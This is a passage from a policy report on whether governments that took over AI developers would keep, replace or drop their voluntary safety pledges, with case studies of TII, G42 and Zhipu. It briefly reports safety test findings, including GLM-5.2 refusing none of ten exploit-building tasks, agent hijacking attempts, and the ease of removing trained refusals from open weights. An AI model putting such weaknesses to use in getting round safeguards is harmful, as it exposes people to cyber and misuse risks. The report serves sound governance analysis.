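These results count against the idea that state owners are bad for voluntary standards in general. They are weaker evidence about takeovers, because the study mainly compares different companies rather than following the same ones from private to state control. Listed companies also have private shareholders and must publish more than a wholly state-owned company. The weak result on governance matters most for an AI developer, because its framework depends on who can overrule whom.

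### What international standards expect of a state owner

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under Principle 4, states should take "additional steps" to protect people from abuses by companies they own or control. Where appropriate, these include requiring human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for harm it might cause, acts to prevent it and reports what it has done. According to the commentary, the case for such steps is stronger the closer a company is to the state, partly because the state has more power over it.

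Due diligence of this kind overlaps with undertakings I to III, since a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten people's right to life. A government that took over a developer and dropped its risk assessments would therefore go against principle 4. But the Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and principle 4 does not require a state to keep a particular code the company had joined.

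The OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* set out in more detail how a state should act as an owner. Under them, the state should set clear objectives for its companies, publish those objectives, and leave management to the boards. It should keep its roles as owner and regulator separate. It should also expect high standards of responsible conduct from them. The 2024 revision added a chapter on sustainability that covers targets, risk management and disclosure.

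An owner that followed these guidelines would probably make a developer's safety framework part of its published objectives. Ministers who wanted to weaken the framework would then do so by openly changing those objectives instead of privately instructing the chief executive. But the guidelines are a recommendation, and they are written for enterprises that do business, so they would not cover a laboratory inside a defence ministry.

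### Which conditions would hold for an AI developer

Several things helped to keep the earlier codes going, and most of them would be weaker in AI.

| What kept a code going | State-owned AI company | Laboratory inside a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders who made the code a condition | Possible if it still borrows from banks | No, because taxpayers fund it |
| Foreign customers and governments | Yes, if it sells models abroad | Only allies who share its models |
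| Private or foreign shareholders | Only after a partial takeover | None |
| An owner that leaves decisions to the board | Possible if the state plans to resell | No |
| A body that collects reports and can delist members | None exists for the Seoul commitments | None exists for the Seoul commitments |

Foreign customers are the most promising of these. A nationalized American developer that wanted to keep selling to European businesses would have a commercial reason to maintain a safety framework, in addition to its duties under EU law. The commercial reason would not apply to models it built only for its own government.

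Lenders are less likely to help. The whale panel's conditions worked because the project needed foreign money it could not easily get elsewhere. A government that wants an advanced model badly enough to take over a company would probably pay for the computers itself. Even if banks insisted on a safety framework, their influence would end once the developer repaid them, as appears to have happened at Sakhalin.

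The promises that lasted also required little of the new owners. Ships can keep to a corridor and a speed limit without reducing how much gas Sakhalin Energy sells, and a report to the Global Compact takes a few weeks of staff time. Undertaking IV, however, could deprive a government of the model it had nationalized the company to get. The closest parallel at Sakhalin is the rerouted pipeline, which the company agreed to while it was privately owned and still needed the banks' approval.

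## The state-linked signatories: TII, G42 and Zhipu

Three organisations already had close ties to a state when they agreed to the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is part of the government of Abu Dhabi, one of the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by a senior state official. Zhipu, a Beijing company that now trades as Z.ai, has several Chinese cities among its investors. Of the three, only G42 is known to have published a safety framework.

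### Who owns and controls them

TII is the applied research institute of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which Abu Dhabi's government set up in 2020 to direct the emirate's research. TII has no private shareholders. It is the closest of the three signatories to a state organ, and its releases would probably count as acts of the UAE under the rules of attribution.

G42 is harder to classify because it does not publish a full list of its shareholders. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, owns part of the company, as do American investors. Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. State control is difficult to separate from private control because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.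 G42 therefore falls somewhere between a state-owned enterprise and a private company with state investors.

Zhipu is closer to being a private company. Researchers from Tsinghua University, a public university, founded it in 2019. According to the brokerage Webull, it raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight funding rounds before its stock market listing, some of it from state-owned investors. In March 2025, investment funds and companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of about 1.8 billion yuan. The size of the state's current stake is difficult to work out because cities often invest through funds that also hold private money.

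Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to its lawyers, Linklaters (2026). Its chairman, Liu Debing, held 20.82% of all the shares that day, according to the financial data service etnet. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) names Liu and the founder Tang Jie as the key controlling shareholders. Zhipu therefore looks like a private company with state investors.

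The Chinese state has other ways to influence Zhipu. The company's planned second listing in Shanghai needs approval from China's securities regulator, according to a stock exchange filing by Zhipu from June 2026. In January 2025 the US government restricted exports to Zhipu on the grounds that the company was helping to modernise China's armed forces, which Zhipu denied.

### TII

TII is among the six signatories without a framework on METR's list, and no later source shows that it has published one.

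TII has a partial excuse, because the commitments cover only frontier AI and TII has moved away from the most advanced models. Its Falcon 180B was among the strongest openly available models in 2023. After signing, it released much smaller ones, including Falcon 3 in December 2024, with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Falcon-H1 in May 2025, with up to 34 billion. TII designed these models to run cheaply and promoted them mainly with capability scores. They probably added little to the risk of a catastrophe.

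But every signatory to the Seoul text agreed to publish a framework, with no exception for developers that had fallen behind. TII could have written a short one explaining why its models were below any dangerous level and what would change that. METR offers an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI, and Naver and Cohere, which also weren't leading the field, published frameworks. TII also releases its models' weights for anyone to download, so it could not recall a model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

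### G42's framework

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, with help from METR and SaferAI. It covers two risks, biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. G42's press release (2025) mentioned "autonomous decision-making risks", and The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) also listed autonomous operations. But G42's own summary describes autonomy and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions".

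When a model reaches a capability threshold in either area, G42 is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. The framework has four levels of protection against misuse and four against theft.

| Level | Deployment: preventing misuse | Security: preventing theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks | No significant security risk, so G42 could release the model openly |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts and detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
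| 3 | Attacks by testers and a gradual release | Encryption, access that needs more than one person's approval, and checks on every request |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

G42's summary is least specific about level 4, where the danger would be greatest.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance and responds to incidents. Its four named members in February 2025 were all G42 executives: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, led the board and was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that develops the Jais language models, so he oversaw compliance for models that his own company made.

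G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases over more than a year, starting with governance and basic security. It promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a public transparency report. It also launched a public leaderboard that compares models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 24%, the third-highest score of the twelve they assessed. It scored 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic's 49%, but 17% for identifying risks. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped write the framework. The ranking therefore warrants some caution, although they published their reasoning for each score.

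In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in October 2025, G42 describes a two-year plan and says it intends to update the report every year. By then G42 had a Frontier AI Governance and Sensitive Use Case Committee, which has to approve frontier and other high-risk uses before deployment. A separate review committee can recommend changes or, in extreme cases, halt a project. An executive council above both committees gets its authority from G42's chief executive and reports to the company's board, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. The report describes the council as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it was only just starting work.

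It is less clear whether the external reviews took place. The report's table of contents lists risk assessments and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but no outside review of the framework. G42 may have commissioned a review without publishing it. Until it publishes one, outsiders have to rely on G42's own account of whether it follows the framework.

The models provide only a little more evidence. G42 released a 70-billion-parameter Jais model in August 2024, before it had a framework. In September 2025, G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, launched K2 Think, an open reasoning model whose development the university led. K2 Think's technical report includes safety tests, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. These tests measure how well a model's safeguards work, whereas G42's thresholds concern what the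 model could help someone do if those safeguards failed.

### Zhipu's models

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Two more signed later. Zhang and colleagues found in a June 2026 conference paper that none of the three had published a framework.

TII's excuse is much less convincing for Zhipu. In February 2026, *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reported that Zhipu's model of that name was the first open-weight model to score 50 on a widely used index of AI capability. Its successor, GLM-5.2, came out on 16 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

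CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu had reported no results on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it was working as an agent.

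CAISI is part of a government that treats Zhipu as a security concern, so its choice of comparisons deserves some scrutiny. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu may add to its online service, but tested the American models with the filters the public encounters. The results are therefore a better guide to what someone could do with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 than to how Zhipu's online service behaves.

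Zhipu was more cautious with its next model. On 14 August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios reported that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

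The weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 are now public. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The model solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours on one test of building exploits, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. In the card, Zhipu describes at length how it measured capability, but includes no safety evaluation or threshold.

The delay resembled what undertaking IV requires, since Zhipu held back a model because of a severe risk. However, undertaking IV makes release depend on whether the remaining risk is below a threshold, whereas Zhipu announced the length of the delay in advance. Zhipu's safeguards included screening requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, and can use known methods to remove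 the trained refusals. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

Zhipu must follow Chinese safety rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, regulations from 2023 require providers of public chatbots that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers reliability, individual rights and whether the model upholds "core socialist values". The rules mostly concern content and security rather than catastrophic risks. In 2025, a government-affiliated institute tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and judged two of them high-risk. Zhipu's models are therefore tested even though the company has no framework, but outsiders have no published standard by which to judge its decisions.

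Zhipu's interests sometimes differ from the state's. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tang Jie argued that security came from openness, while the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models. With such limits, the government could keep Zhipu's most dangerous models off the internet without buying any shares in the company.

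### What the three cases can show about a takeover

One of the three state-linked signatories had published a framework by December 2025, compared with eleven of the other seventeen. With so few organisations, this difference could easily be due to chance. If the twelve frameworks had been distributed at random among the twenty signatories, these three would have had at most one between them about a third of the time.

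The pattern within the group does not suggest that more state control leads to less disclosure either. Neither TII, which has the closest ties to a state, nor Zhipu, which probably has the loosest, published a framework. Country may explain Zhipu's case better than ownership does, because the other two Chinese signatories did not publish one either. The comparison also depends on which companies count as state-linked. France's public investment bank has invested in Mistral, which had not published a framework.

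One counterexample is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed non-profit that is not a signatory. It published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release. A body close to the Chinese state was therefore willing to write down the kind of thresholds that Zhipu had promised but not published.

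None of the three changed hands after signing, so they cannot show whether a new state owner would keep a company's earlier pledges. TII, the closest of the three to a ministry laboratory, was already a government body when it signed. It missed a voluntary deadline without any obvious penalty, but private companies missed the same deadline. A better test would follow one company through a change of control, for example by checking whether G42 kept its framework and published its external reviews if its American investors left.

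G42 shows that a developer chaired by a national security adviser can publish a relatively detailed framework. But it had an unusual reason to reassure foreigners, because it needed advanced American chips that it could not import without US government approval. Microsoft's investment came with a binding agreement on security and responsible use, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. A US government that took over an American developer would not face the same pressure, because it issues those export licences itself.

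## Whether governments would keep, replace or drop the pledges

The law would leave a new state owner largely free to keep or abandon a pledge, so what happened to it would depend mostly on what the government wanted. The government could keep the pledge, following the Seoul commitments and the developer's current framework even when undertaking IV delayed a model it needed. It could replace the pledge with its own rules on the same risks. Or it could drop the pledge without replacing it, either openly or by quietly ceasing to apply it.

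Almost any government would write some rules for a laboratory it owned, so it can be hard to tell whether it has replaced a pledge or dropped it. It has replaced the pledge, rather than dropped it, if the new rules still set a limit on risk and require stopping a model that exceeds it. A ministry that tested its models carefully but deployed them regardless of the results would have dropped undertaking IV.

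### Reasons to drop the pledge

A government would most likely take over a developer because it feared falling behind another country. It would then have little patience with a rule that might make it wait while its rival carried on. Companies face this pressure too, and Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its own policy. Unlike a company, a government can also negotiate limits with the rival state. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did so in 1963, when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a training run is much easier to hide than an atmospheric explosion, which can be detected from far away.

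Secrecy would make the pledge easier to drop. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models already has secret thresholds and a secret list of covered models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to publish the framework. The secret thresholds may be stricter than the companies' own, but voters would have no way of knowing if officials later relaxed them.

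Few outsiders would also be able to enforce the pledge against a nationalized laboratory. The lack of an enforcer would not itself give a government a motive to drop the pledge, and OpenAI paused work on Astra even though nobody could force it to. But a government with another motive to drop the pledge would meet little resistance.

The last reason is financial. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, the newsletter author scenarica argues that a state with shares in a developer will hesitate to stop a profitable model. If the US government owned 5% of OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, and a safety agency's six-month hold on a release cut that value by a tenth, the public's stake would lose about $4.3 billion. Whoever managed the stake would have a professional duty to point this out. The essay cites Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who also worries about governments enforcing safety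 rules against their own investments.

In the essay's account, AI differs from the banks and carmakers that Washington rescued in 2008 and 2009, where the regulator and the shareholder both wanted a healthy company. General Motors fits that account less neatly. In April 2010, when the US Treasury owned about 61% of the company, federal agencies issued much stricter fuel-economy rules that were costly for a carmaker's owner. The same year, the road safety regulator decided not to investigate a defect in GM cars that was later linked to more than a hundred deaths. It had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any shares, so government ownership is a poor explanation for the 2010 decision.

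A loss of $4.3 billion is also small compared with the cost of a catastrophe, which would fall far more on a government than on an ordinary shareholder. The argument is most persuasive for a minority stake in a listed company, where the government can see every day how caution affects the share price. It hardly applies to a laboratory inside a defence ministry, which has no share price, so the temptation there would be the model's military usefulness.

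### Reasons to keep or replace it

Voters might punish a government that was careless with a laboratory it owned. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July. But voters are more likely to demand safe AI in general than a particular company's framework, which few of them have read. Their pressure therefore gives a government more reason to replace the pledge than to keep it. It also cannot affect a release they never hear about.

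Staff know the company's safety framework well, and a government that dropped it might lose the researchers it took over the company to get. But most would probably stay, judging by the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on its own bomb, but hardly any of his colleagues followed. AI researchers have more alternatives than he did, unless the government also nationalizes the other companies that might hire them.

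Allied governments might object if they had relied on the pledge. Their behaviour in 2026 suggests they care at least as much about access to the models. When Washington lifted the export controls that had made Anthropic withdraw two models, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) expected many allies to applaud, because such models help defend against cyberattacks worldwide. These allies would probably accept a replacement for the developer's framework as long as they could still use the models.

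The best-supported reason is the state's interest in avoiding a disaster. President Trump began his second term by promising to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that fifteen months later his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, because Anthropic's Mythos and then an OpenAI model were so good at finding security flaws. In June the White House asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6, which had crossed the company's own high-risk threshold for cyber capability, and OpenAI at first gave the model to only about twenty vetted partners.

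In that case a government reinforced a company's threshold without owning any of the company, but it was guarding against what other people might do with the model. A government may judge its own use more leniently, and governments often exempt themselves from the rules they make for others. After a cyberattack on Britain's pensions ministry in November 2026, ministers promised to pass a bill with tougher security rules for hospitals, energy companies and data centres, but promised only to review whether the rules should apply to government services.

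### Public ownership as a safeguard or a threat

Senator Bernie Sanders thinks public ownership would make AI safer, because his proposed commission could block harmful decisions. The ban on selling the fund's shares partly answers the objection about money, since a fall in their price would matter less. But the fund would also pay every American a yearly dividend, and a commission that halted a profitable model would have to explain the smaller payment.

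Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to small equity stakes as well as outright nationalization, since in both cases officials would decide which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His main concerns are innovation and freedom, but his argument also applies to safety. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company, and a government that owned every leading developer would face no such refusal. scenarica reads Anthropic's reluctance to discuss equity, and its preference for a tax on the industry, as protecting this independence. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), by the journalist Mike Masnick, describes the stakes more cynically, as the president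 demanding a cut from companies he might otherwise attack.

Private developers may be a weak check, though. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies have weakened their safety commitments as the profits at stake have grown. It finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no robust commitment against releasing models they themselves consider highly dangerous. If that is right, a takeover would remove less protection than Thierer's argument implies, though the company and the government could still no longer disagree in public.

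OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic governments should set the rules, and it asks Congress to require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluators could recommend safeguards but not block a model, so the company would keep the final decision on release. This arrangement suits OpenAI, but it would also preserve an outside evaluator, which a nationalized laboratory would lack.

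### What governments have done with earlier AI promises

No government has yet inherited a developer's pledge, but several have had to decide what to do with AI promises made by a previous administration or someone else.

Seven companies made eight safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models, to share information about risks and to protect model weights. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Wang and colleagues note that President Trump's revocation of Biden's main AI order in January 2025 did not undo the commitments.

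The companies could then choose whether to keep the commitments. In March 2025 Anthropic removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website, according to a watchdog group cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. In July 2026 Anthropic was still linking its safety practices to the Seoul commitments on the same part of its site. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal also describes the White House commitments as something developers have "already adopted". A new government can therefore let a voluntary promise fade without renouncing it.

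The administration treated its predecessor's own rule differently. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump abolished that requirement and did not replace it for more than sixteen months. In June 2026, after Mythos alarmed the government, he signed an order inviting companies to submit their models for voluntary review. PPC Land, a marketing news site, called the order structurally very similar to Biden's.

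The Paris summit of February 2025 is weaker evidence because it produced no limit on dangerous models for a new government to reject. Britain and the United States had both changed governments since Seoul, and both refused to sign the final statement, which 61 countries and regional blocs endorsed, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, and Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

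A year later the United States did sign a summit declaration, in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries (MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026)). The declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). This administration evidently does not object to safety promises as long as companies make them and no international body supervises them.

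The White House obtained its own set of pledges on 29 September 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, is a two-page agreement between the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All six companies are also signatories to the Seoul commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

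In December the companies each agreed to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that none of these deadlines requires the auditors to finish their work. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that arranged the agreement, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. If the state took over a company, officials like these might oversee a laboratory that they also wanted to use.

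In a more ambitious proposal, Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards.

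| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Manchester Compact, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | None specified | Thresholds set by each company | None specified, but minimum internal standards are due in January 2027 | None so far |
| Duty to withhold a dangerous model | Only a general aim of safety before release | Yes, undertaking IV | Companies must fix problems they find | People must be able to step in |
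| Outside checks | Outside testers | Company explains outsiders' role, if any | External auditor or evaluator | Independent experts |
| Who promises | Companies | Companies | Companies | G20 governments, if they agree |

The accord is firmer on outside checks than the Seoul text, but neither the accord nor the British proposal contains anything like undertaking IV. These governments seem to prefer procedures to a rule that could stop a model when they write or sponsor safety promises.

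Burnham may find agreement difficult. The G20's previous text on the subject, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity and economic growth. In September 2026 all G20 members, including China, endorsed American-backed principles that favour light regulation.

### An American, a British and a Chinese takeover

An American government would probably replace the pledge. It already has a review process, an accord and a testing centre, and it would have little reason to follow a framework written by executives it had just displaced. The published rules would probably resemble the accord, with its teams and auditors, and the thresholds would probably be secret. The government would probably drop undertaking IV for models that the military or the intelligence agencies wanted, given how the Pentagon reacted to two much narrower restrictions from Anthropic.

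One can be fairly confident that this administration would not keep the pledge as written, but much less confident about how strict its replacement would be. The administration reversed its policy on reviewing models within a year and a half, and another president might reverse that policy again. The form of the takeover also matters. If the government bought shares in a company that kept selling to the public, the existing framework would probably survive for a while, since replacing it would take effort and alarm customers.

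Britain would probably also replace the pledge with rules that were more public and drew on the AI Security Institute's work. In the letter that Burnham cited, the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and a government that had published such a warning would find it embarrassing to drop all limits on its own laboratory. This prediction is less certain than the American one because it rests mainly on statements and the compact is only a proposal. No Seoul signatory has its headquarters in Britain, so a British takeover today could reach only a foreign company's local operations. If Britain took over Google DeepMind's operations in London, for example, the pledge would still belong to Google.

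A state owner would have less to keep in China, because none of the three Chinese signatories is known to have published a framework. It would inherit only the general Seoul text and would probably rely on the country's existing system of registration and security assessments, perhaps with added limits on releasing model weights. China signed the Paris statement and endorsed the G20 principles, but neither contains a threshold that a Chinese laboratory would have to observe. A Chinese takeover would therefore probably not preserve a detailed public pledge. It is much harder to predict whether the state would stop a dangerous model of its own, since its decision and the test results behind it could both remain secret.
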